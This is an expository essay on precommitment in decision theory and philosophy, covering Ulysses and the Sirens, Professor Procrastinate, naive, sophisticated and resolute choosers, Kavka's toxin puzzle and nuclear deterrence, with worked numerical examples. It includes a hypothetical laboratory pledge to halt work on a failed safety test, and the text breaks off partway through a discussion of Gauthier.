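# Evaluating precommitments: when a plan is wise to choose and when it is wise to follow

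## What is the difference between choosing a plan and following it?

A precommitment is a decision made now about what to do later if some condition arises. For example, an employee arranges for part of each month's pay to go into a pension fund, and accepts a penalty for stopping. A government announces that it will retaliate if another state attacks it. A company that develops AI systems promises to halt work if a test shows that one of them is dangerous. Each of these decisions can be judged twice, first when it is adopted and again when the condition has arisen and the response is due. The two judgements can differ, because it can be sensible to adopt a plan that one would rather not carry out when the time comes, and a mistake to adopt a plan that would work well on the day. Economists and philosophers study such problems as part of dynamic choice, the theory of decisions that an agent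 makes one after another.

A *plan*, or policy, is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation that may arise. A *precommitment* is a plan that an agent adopts before its condition arises and intends to keep even if keeping it is then unattractive. Taking an umbrella if it rains is a plan but hardly a precommitment, because people still want to take one when it rains. The *trigger* is the condition under which the plan requires the promised response. A *binding device* is anything that prevents the agent from departing from the plan or penalizes doing so. *Adoption effects* are consequences of holding or announcing the plan that occur whether or not the trigger ever arises.

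An intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, pointed out that some intentions also have "autonomous effects", which do not depend on anyone performing the intended act. His main case was a nation that intends to answer a nuclear attack in kind. If the intention deters the enemy, the nation gets the whole benefit without firing a missile. Kavka argued that a moral assessment of such an intention has to count these effects, and an assessment of whether the plan is prudent has to count them for the same reason. In his later toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays a person for intending to drink a mild poison and nothing for drinking it, so the only benefit is an autonomous effect of the intention.

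### Ulysses at the mast

The usual illustration of precommitment comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) has to sail past the island of the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he pleads for release. He hears the song, and the ship sails on. The trigger is the song, the promised response is to keep sailing, and the ropes are the binding device.

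In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), the economist Peter Hammond divides the story of Ulysses and the Sirens into four decision trees. In the first, a naive sailor sees two routes home, a direct one past the island and a slower detour, and takes the direct one. The second tree adds a choice he overlooked. Once he is within earshot of the Sirens, he must either sail on or stay and die. No earlier sailor had had the willpower to sail on, so anyone who knows this takes the detour. Circe's advice then adds wax in the third tree and ropes in the fourth, and the direct route becomes safe again. The crew can still tie the knots after steering towards the island, but they must do it before Ulysses hears the singing. Hammond reads the story as a case of growing knowledge, in which Circe keeps enlarging the set of options Ulysses can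 compare, whereas most writers have treated it as a case of changing tastes. A plan can therefore only be judged against the alternatives. For example, going near the island is foolish if the only alternative is the detour, but clever once ropes are available.

Ulysses would most like to reach Ithaca without being tied to the mast. His second choice is to reach it after the humiliation of being tied up, and his last is to stay with the Sirens. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson use this ranking in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* to distinguish three kinds of chooser. A *naive* chooser picks the plan with the best outcome, which is to sail unbound and then continue home, and ignores his own prediction that he won't continue. A *sophisticated* chooser takes that prediction into account. If Ulysses is certain to stay once he hears the song, sailing unbound means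 staying with the Sirens, so he does better to be tied up. A *resolute* chooser, in suitable cases, keeps to the plan that looked best at the outset, even if he would now prefer to depart from it. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Ulysses is not a suitable case because the song changes what he wants, so a resolute chooser in his position would also have himself tied to the mast. They also doubt that it makes sense for anyone to choose against his present preferences for the sake of a plan. They argue that if a person cares about honouring earlier commitments, that concern is already among his preferences, so he isn't choosing against them when he keeps his word.

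Precommitment devices need not be as extreme as ropes. Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), separates devices that work by force from those that only change the incentives, such as a savings scheme with a month's notice and a penalty for withdrawal, or a promise to a friend by someone who hates breaking promises. The political theorist Jon Elster, who made Ulysses a standard case, uses "precommitment" more strictly and, in *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2009), treats it as the same idea as self-binding. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) reports Elster's definition, on which an agent commits herself when she acts now so that she later has only some of the options she would otherwise have had, so a bare resolution does not qualify. This definition is clear, but it leaves out many public pledges, which close off no options and have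 only the pledger's word behind them. The wider sense of the word is more useful because whether to make and keep such pledges is a real question.

Ulysses gives his crew an order and later begs them to ignore it. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how they know which Ulysses to trust. The order does not deserve more trust just because it came first. Verbeek's essay suggests that the answer depends on what caused the change of mind. It gives the example of an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive, has noticed that older boys do not, and expects to change his mind. He should not resolve now to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think that his judgement at sixteen will be worse, and what is good for him will really have changed. Ulysses does have a reason to distrust his later judgement, since he knows what the song does to people. A change of mind at the trigger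 therefore does not by itself discredit either the earlier or the later judgement.

### The two evaluations

The evaluations of choosing a plan and following it differ for Ulysses because his desires change. They can also differ when an agent's desires stay the same, and writing out both evaluations helps show how.

**Value of choosing** = adoption effects + (chance of the trigger × expected result of what the agent will then do)

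**Value of following** = expected result of responding − expected result of departing, given that the trigger has arisen

The agent evaluates choosing a plan *ex ante*, before knowing whether the trigger will arise, and measures everything relative to the best alternative plan. The agent evaluates following the plan *ex post*, at least with respect to the trigger. Other facts may still be unknown. For example, the agent may know that a fire alarm has rung but not whether there is a fire.

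The wording is "what the agent will then do" rather than "what the plan prescribes" because the agent may not follow the plan. If the agent is going to abandon the plan at the trigger, the results of keeping it do not belong in the sum, and including them is the naive sailor's mistake.

Suppose, however, that the agent will keep the plan, and that the alternative is to adopt nothing and behave at the trigger as a departing agent would. Then the second term in the value of choosing is the chance of the trigger multiplied by the value of following. If the trigger is possible, this term has the same sign as the value of following. So without adoption effects, the two evaluations must agree on whether the plan is good or bad, as long as the agent's aims and estimates stay the same. They can disagree because the agent's desires change, as Ulysses' do, because there is a better alternative plan,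 or because of adoption effects. Adoption effects occur whether or not the trigger does, so they are not multiplied by its chance.

### Two senses of "wise to follow"

A plan may be "wise to follow" in the sense that it would turn out well if someone carried it out, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The value of following measures this when the response is judged on its own results. The phrase can also mean that an agent who has adopted the plan is right to carry it out, partly because they adopted it.

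Adopting a plan can create ordinary reasons to follow it. For example, breaking a public promise damages trust, and people who relied on the promise may have a claon the person who made it. These reasons did not exist before the promise, and they belong in the comparison between following the plan and departing from it. It is much less clear whether merely having decided on a plan gives anyone a reason to follow it.

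Verbeek illustrates the difference between choosing a plan and following it with a suburban Ulysses who is on his way home from the office. Ulysses has decided to walk past a bar called the Sirens, but he knows that he will want to go in when his friends call out. On what Verbeek calls the primacy of action view, his plan is rational only if going home would be rational when his friends call, even if he had no plan. On the rival view, the primacy of planning, his reasons for settling on a plan can include some that no longer apply when he acts, such as the wish to avoid a hurried mistake. On this view, once Ulysses has settled on a plan, he should not reconsider it unless he learns something new.

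The standard complaint is that this lets people create reasons out of nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping. John Broome, as Verbeek presents him, answers that a decision creates no reason. Someone who has decided must either carry the decision out or give it up, and is at fault only if he does neither. Verbeek replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it on heads and Jane on tails, and the coin lands tails. Fairness now requires her to give it to Jane, but only because of what she decided before the toss. The example is a good one, but apart from fairness the options are tied and nothing is lost by giving the treat to Jane, so it does not show that a past decision can outweigh a serious loss at the moment of action. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold a similar view, that an agent who did well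 to adopt a plan may be rationally required to carry it out even at a loss. Andreou notes that many philosophers find this implication unacceptable.

Part of the difficulty is that choosing a plan and following it are judged from different standpoints. Bermúdez (2010) argues that resolute choice cannot guide action from the perspective that makes it look right. Someone surveying the whole sequence can see that people who stick to their plans do better, but someone who has reached the moment to act has only the remaining options. The forum post *Coherent Care* argues against simply treating the evaluation of policies and the evaluation of acts as separate questions with separate answers, because an agent is, at bottom, a collection of related decisions with some continuity of purpose. If so, conflicting verdicts are a problem for the agent, and labelling them as answers to different questions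 doesn't resolve it.

### A halting pledge in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory pledges to halt its work if a safety test signals danger. There is a 10% chance that the test will do so. If it does, there is a 30% chance that the danger is real and a 70% chance that it is a false alarm. In arbitrary units, halting gains 100 if the danger is real and loses 20 if it is a false alarm. The alternative, making no pledge and continuing whatever the test shows, has a value of zero. Breaking the pledge carries no penalty, so these figures concern the first sense of "wise to follow".

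Once the test has fired, halting is worth

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 30 − 14 = +16.

In advance, when the test has a one-in-ten chance of firing, that comes to +1.6. If adopting the pledge has no effects of its own, the pledge is wise both to choose and to follow.

Now suppose that adopting the pledge causes a loss of 3, because staff who know what would happen to their project if the test fired avoid running it. (The 3 covers that whole loss, and the chance of firing stays at 10% to keep the sum simple.) The value of choosing the pledge falls to 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, while the value of following it is still +16. The laboratory should not make this pledge, but if it had made it and the test fired, it should halt. These values are still measured against making no pledge and carrying on even if the test fires. If the laboratory could trust itself to run the test and halt without a pledge, that alternative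 would be worth +1.6, and the pledge would be worth 3 less.

For the opposite case, suppose that the staff run the test as they should, but that rival laboratories carry on when this one halts. Much of the danger then remains, and halting gains only 20 when the danger is real. Following is worth

0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 20 = 6 − 14 = −8,

or −0.8 in advance. The alternative plan is the same as before: no pledge, and carry on if the test fires. On these figures alone the pledge is a bad idea at both times. But suppose that it also brings a benefit of 3, because regulators and customers trust a laboratory that has made it. The value of choosing rises to 3 − 0.8 = +2.2, and the value of following stays at −8.

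That benefit depends on other people expecting the laboratory to keep its pledge. They can do the same calculation, and if they foresee that the laboratory will carry on when the day comes to avoid the −8 from halting, they have no reason to trust it more, and the benefit of 3 disappears. A third plan, making the pledge and then breaking it, would be worth +3 if nobody saw through it. That is more than the +2.2 from honest adoption, so outsiders have good grounds for suspicion. Kavka's nation faces a similar problem, because it fears that leaks or espionage would expose a bluff. A binding device would help. If breaking the pledge carried a penalty of 10, halting would be better than carrying on by 2. Outsiders could work that out too, and a laboratory that kept its word would never incur the penalty.

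In both cases an adoption effect of 3 overturns a much larger figure at the trigger, because the 3 is certain and the trigger has only one chance in ten. With and without that effect, the example yields all four combinations:

| | Wise to follow (+16): halting averts the danger | Unwise to follow (−8): rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Wise to choose** | No adoption effects: +1.6 | The pledge brings trust worth 3: +2.2 |
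| **Unwise to choose** | Staff avoid the test, at a cost of 3: −1.4 | No adoption effects: −0.8 |

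## Can a plan that is wise to follow be unwise to choose?

A plan can be worth carrying out and still be a mistake to adopt, because the agent may predictably fail to carry it out. Adopting it may also itself cause harm, as in the halting example when staff avoid the safety test. A commitment that was foolish to make can also give the agent reasons to keep it, though it is less clear that the two evaluations conflict in that case.

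### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known case of predictable failure is Professor Procrastinate, whom Jackson and Pargetter (1986) described in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. The professor is invited to review a friend's book. In Baker's retelling in *Knowing Yourself*, the friend thinks clearly but writes obscurely, so the professor could explain merits of the book that other reviewers would overlook. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The next best is that he declines and someone less suited to the task writes it. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, and he knows this is what would happen if he accepted. He could write it, but he would keep putting it off.

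The plan to accept and write the review is wise to follow, because once he has accepted, writing is much better than not writing. But it looks unwise to choose, because if he accepts, he won't write the review.

*Actualists* hold that an agent ought to take an option if what would happen after it is better than what would happen after any alternative. The professor would not write, so on this view he ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that an agent ought to take an option if it belongs to the best course he could carry out over the rest of his life. The professor could accept and write, so on this view he ought to accept. As Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about what the professor could do and what he would do. They disagree about which of these facts determines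 what he ought to do.

The main objection to possibilism is that people who act on it can bring about the worst outcome. In one version of the story, the professor is asked to comment on a student's paper, and the student will kill himself if the professor agrees and then sends nothing. Possibilists must still say that the professor ought to agree, even if he won't send the comments. They reply that he has an unconditional obligation to agree and send the comments, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to send them.

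Possibilists also have to explain why a friend who knows the professor should obviously advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answered that the best advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, adults shouldn't tell him to turn right. This answer can explain the friend's advice, but the professor has to advise himself, and he can hardly be guided by advice he believes to be false. He needs the conditional obligation, and possibilists and actualists agree that under it he should decline.

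Possibilism also seems wrong when only the agent's own interests are at stake. In Christopher Woodard's example, a nervous flyer would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she buys the ticket, she will stay at home. Few people would tell her to buy it.

Actualism has a different fault. It lets people escape obligations because their characters are bad. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but he won't. Actualists have to say he ought to kill someone today. In Baker's example, Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would give up and run. If she presses an alarm instead, half the people in the plant will survive. She can't justify letting the other half die by saying she would otherwise have let everyone die.

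Baker thinks both objections succeed because common-sense morality is inconsistent. People believe they should avoid situations in which they will behave badly. They also believe that having the strongest moral reasons for an act justifies it, and that nobody can justify a lesser wrong by saying he would otherwise freely commit a greater one. These beliefs can't all be true of the professor, who is free to write the review.

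Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept both that the professor ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their explanation of why this is consistent. He ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, so he would have no obligation to decline and would have done everything he ought. The two obligations also come from different comparisons. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes, Jackson and Pargetter distinguish how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Accepting is worse than declining, but accepting and writing is better than every other complete course of action.

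To hold this view, Jackson and Pargetter have to give up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. This harmless-sounding principle is why a plan worth following seems to be worth starting. Giving it up is reasonable here, because the first half of a good plan may be worthless without the second. But they still don't say which of the two obligations takes priority, and the professor has to either accept or decline the invitation.

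### Intermediate views

*Securitists*, such as Douglas Portmore and Jacob Ross, hold that an agent's options are the courses of action he can ensure by what he intends now. Suppose no intention the professor could form today would get him to write next month. Then accepting and writing is not one of today's options, and he should decline. But if he would fail to write only because he would accept while intending to let his friend down, he can form a better intention, so he should accept.

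Portmore adds that the agent must be able to secure the act with attitudes he is allowed to have. In one example, a man can make sure at two o'clock that he will eat a healthy dinner at six only by believing, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Portmore concludes that at two o'clock the man has no obligation to eat the healthy dinner.

Securitism also explains why binding devices matter. If the professor gives a colleague a large sum to keep unless the review arrives on time, he may be able to settle today that he will write it, which would make accepting and writing one of his options. Critics object that securitism, like actualism, excuses people whose bad character prevents them from now securing the best course of action.

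Timmerman and Cohen defend *hybridism*, which has two kinds of "ought". In the version closest to possibilism, the professor has a moral obligation to accept and write, so he does wrong by declining. A separate practical "ought" takes his shortcomings into account. Timmerman explains that it can require someone to do a wrong thing now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. The practical "ought" is close to the value of choosing, because both depend on what the agent will actually do.

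Louise applies the dispute between actualism and possibilism to the decision to commit to a lifetime of sacrifice for others. Someone who could keep such a commitment for decades, but would give up after a month and resent having tried, might do more good by promising a modest monthly donation.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Economists met the same problem when they studied saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to consume over a period and can revise his plan at any time. Strotz showed that the consumer will generally abandon the plan that looked best at the start, even if his tastes and means turn out exactly as he expected. This happens because of how he discounts future pleasures. If the weight he gives to a pleasure depends on how far off it is, that weight changes as time passes,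 which can change which plan is best.

For example, suppose a woman can have a reward of 10 in one year or 15 in two years. She weights rewards a year away by 0.5 and rewards two years away by 0.4. Today the earlier reward is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and the later one 0.4 × 15 = 6, so she plans to wait. A year later, the 10 is immediate and counts in full, while the 15 is a year away and counts as 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. She takes the 10, although she has learned nothing new.

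In Strotz's model, a consumer who keeps reviewing his plan is sure to stick to it only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that a pleasure *t* years away has a weight of *k*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *k* is fixed. If *k* is 0.8, the woman compares 8 with 9.6 today and 10 with 12 next year, so she waits. Strotz thought that anyone who finds this special case realistic has to explain why people would discount that way, and he offered an explanation himself. However, experiments that Andreou cites in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest that people and other animals often switch to a smaller reward as it comes close.

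A consumer who doesn't notice the problem becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift. One who notices it can precommit, either by removing later options or by arranging a penalty for using them. Or he can treat his future disobedience as a constraint, like his budget, and choose the best plan he will actually follow. In 1976 Hammond used the example of a potential addict to contrast naive and sophisticated choice. The potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, but once he had tried it, he would no longer want to stop. The naive chooser tries it and becomes addicted, while the sophisticated one never starts. McClennen's 1990 book, *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended the resolute chooser, who keeps to his original plan.

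A decision tree in Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, drawn to compare moral theories, also shows how the three choosers differ. Alice's former partner invites her to his wedding. Accepting and staying sober is worth +20. Accepting and drinking is worth −20, because she would ruin the day. Declining and working on a research paper is worth +15. Once she is at the wedding, she will want to drink.

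| | When the invitation comes | On the day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Accepts, expecting to stay sober | Drinks | −20 |
| **Sophisticated** | Declines, expecting that she would drink | Works on her paper | +15 |
| **Resolute** | Accepts, planning to stay sober | Stays sober | +20 |

If Alice would drink at the wedding, adopting the plan to attend sober gives her −20, while declining gives her +15, so the plan's value of choosing is −35. Its value of following is +40, because once she is there, staying sober gives +20 and drinking gives −20. If she is resolute, the value of following is the same, but the value of choosing is +5, so the conflict disappears. She could also use a binding device, such as having a friend keep her away from the bar. If this lowers her payoff by 2, attending is worth 18, and she should be willing to accept a reduction of up to 5.

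In practice Alice will be unsure how she will behave. If the chance that she stays sober is *p*, accepting is worth 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 15 only if *p* is above 0.875. With an even chance of staying sober, accepting has an expected value of zero, so she should decline. If she accepts anyway and stays sober, she will have followed a plan that was unwise to choose.

Alice can't raise that probability just by calling herself resolute. Baker makes this point about a tennis player who tends to attack opponents when he loses. If similar resolutions have failed before, he shouldn't plan as though this one will hold, however firm it feels today. Most people seem to give too little weight to predictions about whether they will follow through, or to believe they don't need them. In Hey and Lotito's experiment, *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, most participants were naive or resolute,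 with slightly more naive, and very few were sophisticated.

A predicted failure doesn't always make a plan unwise to choose, however. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy, 2007) gives a decision tree in which an agent can either take a safe 40 or toss a coin. Heads gives her 100, and tails gives her a further choice between 100 and nothing. Van Hees and Roy assume that their agent never makes mistakes, so the toss is worth 100 to her. But even an agent who is certain to choose badly after tails should toss the coin, because the toss is still worth 50. Professor Procrastinate should decline because his failure would leave his friend with something worse than the alternative, not merely because he would fail.

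Predictions about what someone will do can also make only one of two equally good plans wise to choose. In Timmerman and Swenson's example, Apathetic Andy can spend the evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and in either case can give his spare money to charity the next day. Both plans would have equally good results if he carried them out, but he will donate only if he reads Singer, so only the plan that includes reading is wise to choose. Possibilists permit either plan, which is awkward for them because they accuse actualists of being too easy on people with bad characters.

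The conflict between the two evaluations is clearest for the professor, because what counts as a good result stays the same. It is less clear for a consumer like Strotz's, who prefers the earlier reward when it arrives. By his preferences at that moment, the plan to wait is unwise to follow. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in such a change of preference, as long as the consumer takes it into account in advance. Anyone who calls the plan wise to follow therefore has to explain why the consumer's earlier preference should still count then.

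### Plans that do harm once adopted

Some plans are unwise to choose even for people who will certainly carry them out, because adopting the plan changes what others do. Suppose two of a firm's employees receive offers from rival firms each year. Matching an offer costs £10,000 and losing an employee costs £30,000, so matching saves £20,000 each time. The firm then announces that it will match every outside offer. Ten more employees, who would otherwise have stayed without a rise, find outside offers, and each would now leave if the firm refused to match theirs.

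| Policy | Outside offers a year | Yearly cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Never match | 2 | £60,000 |
| Match without announcing it | 2 | £20,000 |
| Announce that it will match | 12 | £120,000 |

Under the announced policy, the firm saves £20,000 each time it matches an offer, so matching is sensible once an offer exists. Adopting the policy was still a mistake, because it made offers so much more common that the firm loses £60,000 more over the year than if it never matched any. The main adoption effect here is a change in how often the trigger arises, whereas in the halting example the chance of the trigger was fixed for simplicity.

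Matching quietly is the cheapest policy, but it may not last. Employees talk to each other, and if they notice that the firm always matches, they will behave as though it had announced the policy. Following a plan silently therefore has an advantage only while nobody can work out what the plan is.

A plan can also change the behaviour of the person who adopts it, even if nobody else knows about it. For example, a couple decide to borrow from their parents if they ever can't pay the rent. If they run out of money, borrowing is better than eviction. But because they know they can fall back on a loan, they save less and run out of money more often. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard.

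An ordinary decision tree can miss these effects. As van Hees and Roy explain, standard decision theory attaches a payoff to each sequence of acts and chance events, so two people who do the same things and have the same luck get the same payoff, whatever they intended beforehand. This is fine for many purposes, because an ideal agent's intention is just a plan that the tree already contains. But it fails for intentions that have effects of their own, and van Hees and Roy extend the theory to cover them. For practical decisions, a simpler remedy is to treat adopting the plan as a separate act with its own consequences, as in the table for the firm.

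The harmful effects of adopting a plan create a real conflict between the two evaluations. The firm keeps the same aims and does exactly what it said it would do, so the self-control that would have solved Alice's problem would not help it.

### Foolish commitments and the bootstrapping objection

A researcher agrees to organize a workshop. In arbitrary units, the work will leave her 12 worse off and the event 7 better off, so agreeing is a net loss of 5. Three months later she has done half the work. She can't undo it, so it no longer affects the comparison. The remaining work will leave her 6 worse off and the event 7 better off, so finishing is a net gain of 1. Cancelling would leave her 3 worse off, because the speakers have booked their travel and would be less willing to work with her again. Finishing is therefore better than cancelling by 4. The plan was unwise to choose but is now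 wise to follow, even leaving aside any moral duty she has to the speakers.

These reasons come from the work she has done and the arrangements other people have made. If she had changed her mind on the first evening, before doing any work or telling anyone, she would have had neither reason. The disputed question is whether her decision alone would have given her some reason to go ahead.

Michael Bratman, who developed the planning theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), raised the bootstrapping objection against the idea that intending to do something always adds to the reasons for doing it. On the first evening, the researcher's reasons count against the workshop by 5. If an intention adds 6, she can make the workshop the right choice simply by deciding to hold it, even though it is no more useful than before and takes just as much work. If an intention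 adds less than 5, it can't make this workshop the right choice, but it could still do so for an option only slightly worse than the alternative. People could then justify some of their mistakes just by deciding to make them.

Bratman nevertheless thought that intentions matter a great deal. In his theory, as van Hees and Roy summarize it, a rational agent's plans are stable, meaning that she doesn't reconsider an intention unless something unforeseen happens. She looks for the means to carry it out and avoids other intentions that conflict with it. For example, someone who intends to hear Bob Dylan in Paris tomorrow evening shouldn't also intend to see a film in Amsterdam at the same time. Such plans save people from deliberating repeatedly and let them coordinate their own activities with each other and with other people's.

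Defenders of plans can therefore point to coordination. Once a person and others have arranged their activities around a plan, abandoning it wastes that work and forces them to start again. This explains why commitments often become worth keeping soon after people make them, but it doesn't answer the bootstrapping objection. These reasons come from what people have done because of the intention, and the researcher has none of them on her first evening.

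The stability of plans supports a different reply. Someone who reopens a decision whenever she feels doubtful will waste time and often change her mind at bad moments. A habit of leaving decisions alone can serve her well overall, even though it will sometimes lead her to follow a bad plan. So it can be reasonable for her to go ahead with the workshop without reconsidering. But this is a reason to have the habit, and it doesn't make the workshop any better. If she does reconsider on the first evening and sees that she will lose 5, stability gives her at most a small reason to continue, which is to avoid weakening a useful habit. Van Hees and Roy's ideal agents can work out the best strategy without effort, so they don't need the habit to save time. For them, an intention is useful only for choosing between equally good plans, unless it has effects of its own.

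John Broome denies that a decision creates a reason, so on his view the researcher may simply give up her decision. But he also described a case in which changing plans does damage. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are so different in value that neither is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham can then reasonably set out for the mountain and reasonably turn back when he reaches it. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having set out, because he has already badly damaged his son's trust. Andreou notes that Abraham can make a series of choices that each make sense and still end up with a worse outcome than he could have had.

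A rule of sticking to plans would prevent this, but only by having Abraham kill Isaac, which counts against the rule. The damage to Isaac's trust also gives Abraham no reason to continue, because the sacrifice would not repair it. The researcher does have a reason to continue, because finishing makes use of the work she has already done. Past effort or harm supports following a plan only if following it makes use of what has already been done or avoids a further loss.

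We can test whether a foolish commitment is really wise to follow by asking whether its response would be worthwhile for someone who had never made the commitment. The firm does better by matching a rival's offer even if it has no policy of doing so, and Alice does better by staying sober even if she arrived at the wedding without a plan. The workshop fails this test because, without the work already done and the speakers' arrangements, it loses 5, just as it did at the start. It is wise to follow only in the second sense, for someone who has already committed herself. She would have done better never to agree, but now that she has agreed, she would do worse to cancel. These two evaluations are consistent because they compare different options.

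## Can a plan that is wise to choose be unwise to follow?

Adopting a plan can bring a benefit even if carrying it out would only do harm. In the halting example, a pledge that earned trust worth 3 was wise to choose, although halting would have lost 8. Philosophers have studied this conflict mainly through two cases, an offer of money for intending to drink a toxin and a threat of nuclear retaliation. In both cases, an agent who could adopt the plan would expect to gain from adopting it. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can adopt it and whether she should then carry it out.

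### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she may then change her mind without losing the money.

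This looks like easy money, and she would gladly put up with a day's illness for a million dollars anyway. But if she plans to collect the money and leave the toxin, she doesn't intend to drink it. She also can't form the intention tonight while planning to drop it in the morning, because someone who already plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. A binding device would help, such as an agreement to give everything she owns to a political party she dislikes if she doesn't drink, but the billionaire's terms rule out such arrangements, along with hiring a hypnotist or forgetting the facts.

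The billionaire pays for the intention to drink, and pays before the afternoon, so the money doesn't depend on whether she drinks. This makes the money an autonomous effect of the intention, and it gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

Suppose the million is worth 100 to her and the illness is worth −10. Adopting the plan and carrying it out gives her 100 − 10 = 90, compared with zero if she refuses the offer. Once the afternoon comes, drinking is worth −10 compared with not drinking. The only trigger is the arrival of the afternoon, which is certain, so the two evaluations can conflict even when the agent knows from the start that she will have to do what she planned.

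Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. Nothing she does tomorrow afternoon can affect whether she has won the money.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will give her a substantial reason not to.
3. She knows this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do something that she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
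5. So she can't form the intention, and she can't win the money.

The fourth step depends on what an intention is. Kavka thinks it is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. If it were instead a command that people give themselves, she could watch the clock and give the command at midnight. In Kavka's view, people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe.

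Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, challenges this step with the case of a man called Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin near him, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it intentionally. Ted receives the billionaire's offer and reasons that, since he is going to drink the toxin anyway, he might as well intend to. He has no reason to drink it, but he has nothing to gain by giving up the intention, so he is confident that he will keep it. If Ted really has the intention, ordinary people may be unable to form it because they believe they won't drink, and only indirectly because they lack a reason to. Mele recognizes that the case is disputable, because many philosophers hold that nobody does anything intentionally without a reason.

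Ted's case may show that Kavka's claim about intentions is too general, but it doesn't help anyone else win the money. Ted will be ill whatever he decides, so the value of following his plan is zero. For an ordinary person it is −10, which is why she doubts she will follow it.

### Threats that only work if nobody has to carry them out

Kavka devised the toxin puzzle after studying nuclear deterrence. In the 1950s, strategists came to accept that fighting a full nuclear war would be suicidal, but argued that threatening one could still be rational. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) examines this policy assuming that the threat works well and carries little risk of having to be carried out. He admits that this is a huge assumption about the real world.

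*Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh, 2013) describes the problem using the head of a superpower, who faces an enemy that may attack and can see through a bluff. She wants as little harm as possible to anyone. She therefore most prefers no attack, then an attack she doesn't answer, and last an attack followed by retaliation, which would only add to the harm. She will face this enemy only once, so retaliating can't discourage later attacks.

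Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. A sincere threat to retaliate reduces the chance of an attack from 50% to 5%.

No threat: 0.5 × −100 = −50

Sincere threat: 0.05 × −150 = −7.5

The value of choosing the threat is therefore +42.5. Making an attack less likely adds 45, and the possibility of having to retaliate subtracts 2.5. If the attack comes anyway, the value of following is −50.

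Not every threat creates this conflict. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, praised Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from the rest. For example, retaliation that would prevent a second attack may be worth carrying out even for a nation that never threatened it. According to Kroon, Lewis also denied that real governments ever held the kind of intention the paradox requires. Kroon thinks they did, though perhaps only as a last resort within a more flexible policy.

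Kavka concluded that it could be right to intend to retaliate, and that some people could form this intention, but that nobody both rational and morally good could. On this view, a rational and good leader would have to corrupt herself first to form it. Kroon argues instead that a fully rational leader can sincerely intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliating would be irrational. This fits better with what the strategists believed, since they thought they were describing how sensible people would behave. But Kroon has to explain how someone can keep an intention that she expects to have every reason to abandon, which Kavka thought impossible.

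Threats differ from the toxin case in a way that became important later. Someone who drinks the toxin still ends up far better off than if she had refused the offer, but a nation that retaliates ends up at −150, worse than anything it would have suffered without the threat.

### Gauthier's first answer

Gauthier rejected the second step of Kavka's argument. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that an agent can have good reason to do something that brings her no further benefit. As MacIntosh summarizes the theory, it is rational to form an intention if forming it gives the agent the best prospects, and it is then rational to act on that intention. On this view, the person who wins the million should drink the toxin, and the nation that made a well-judged threat should retaliate if the threat fails.

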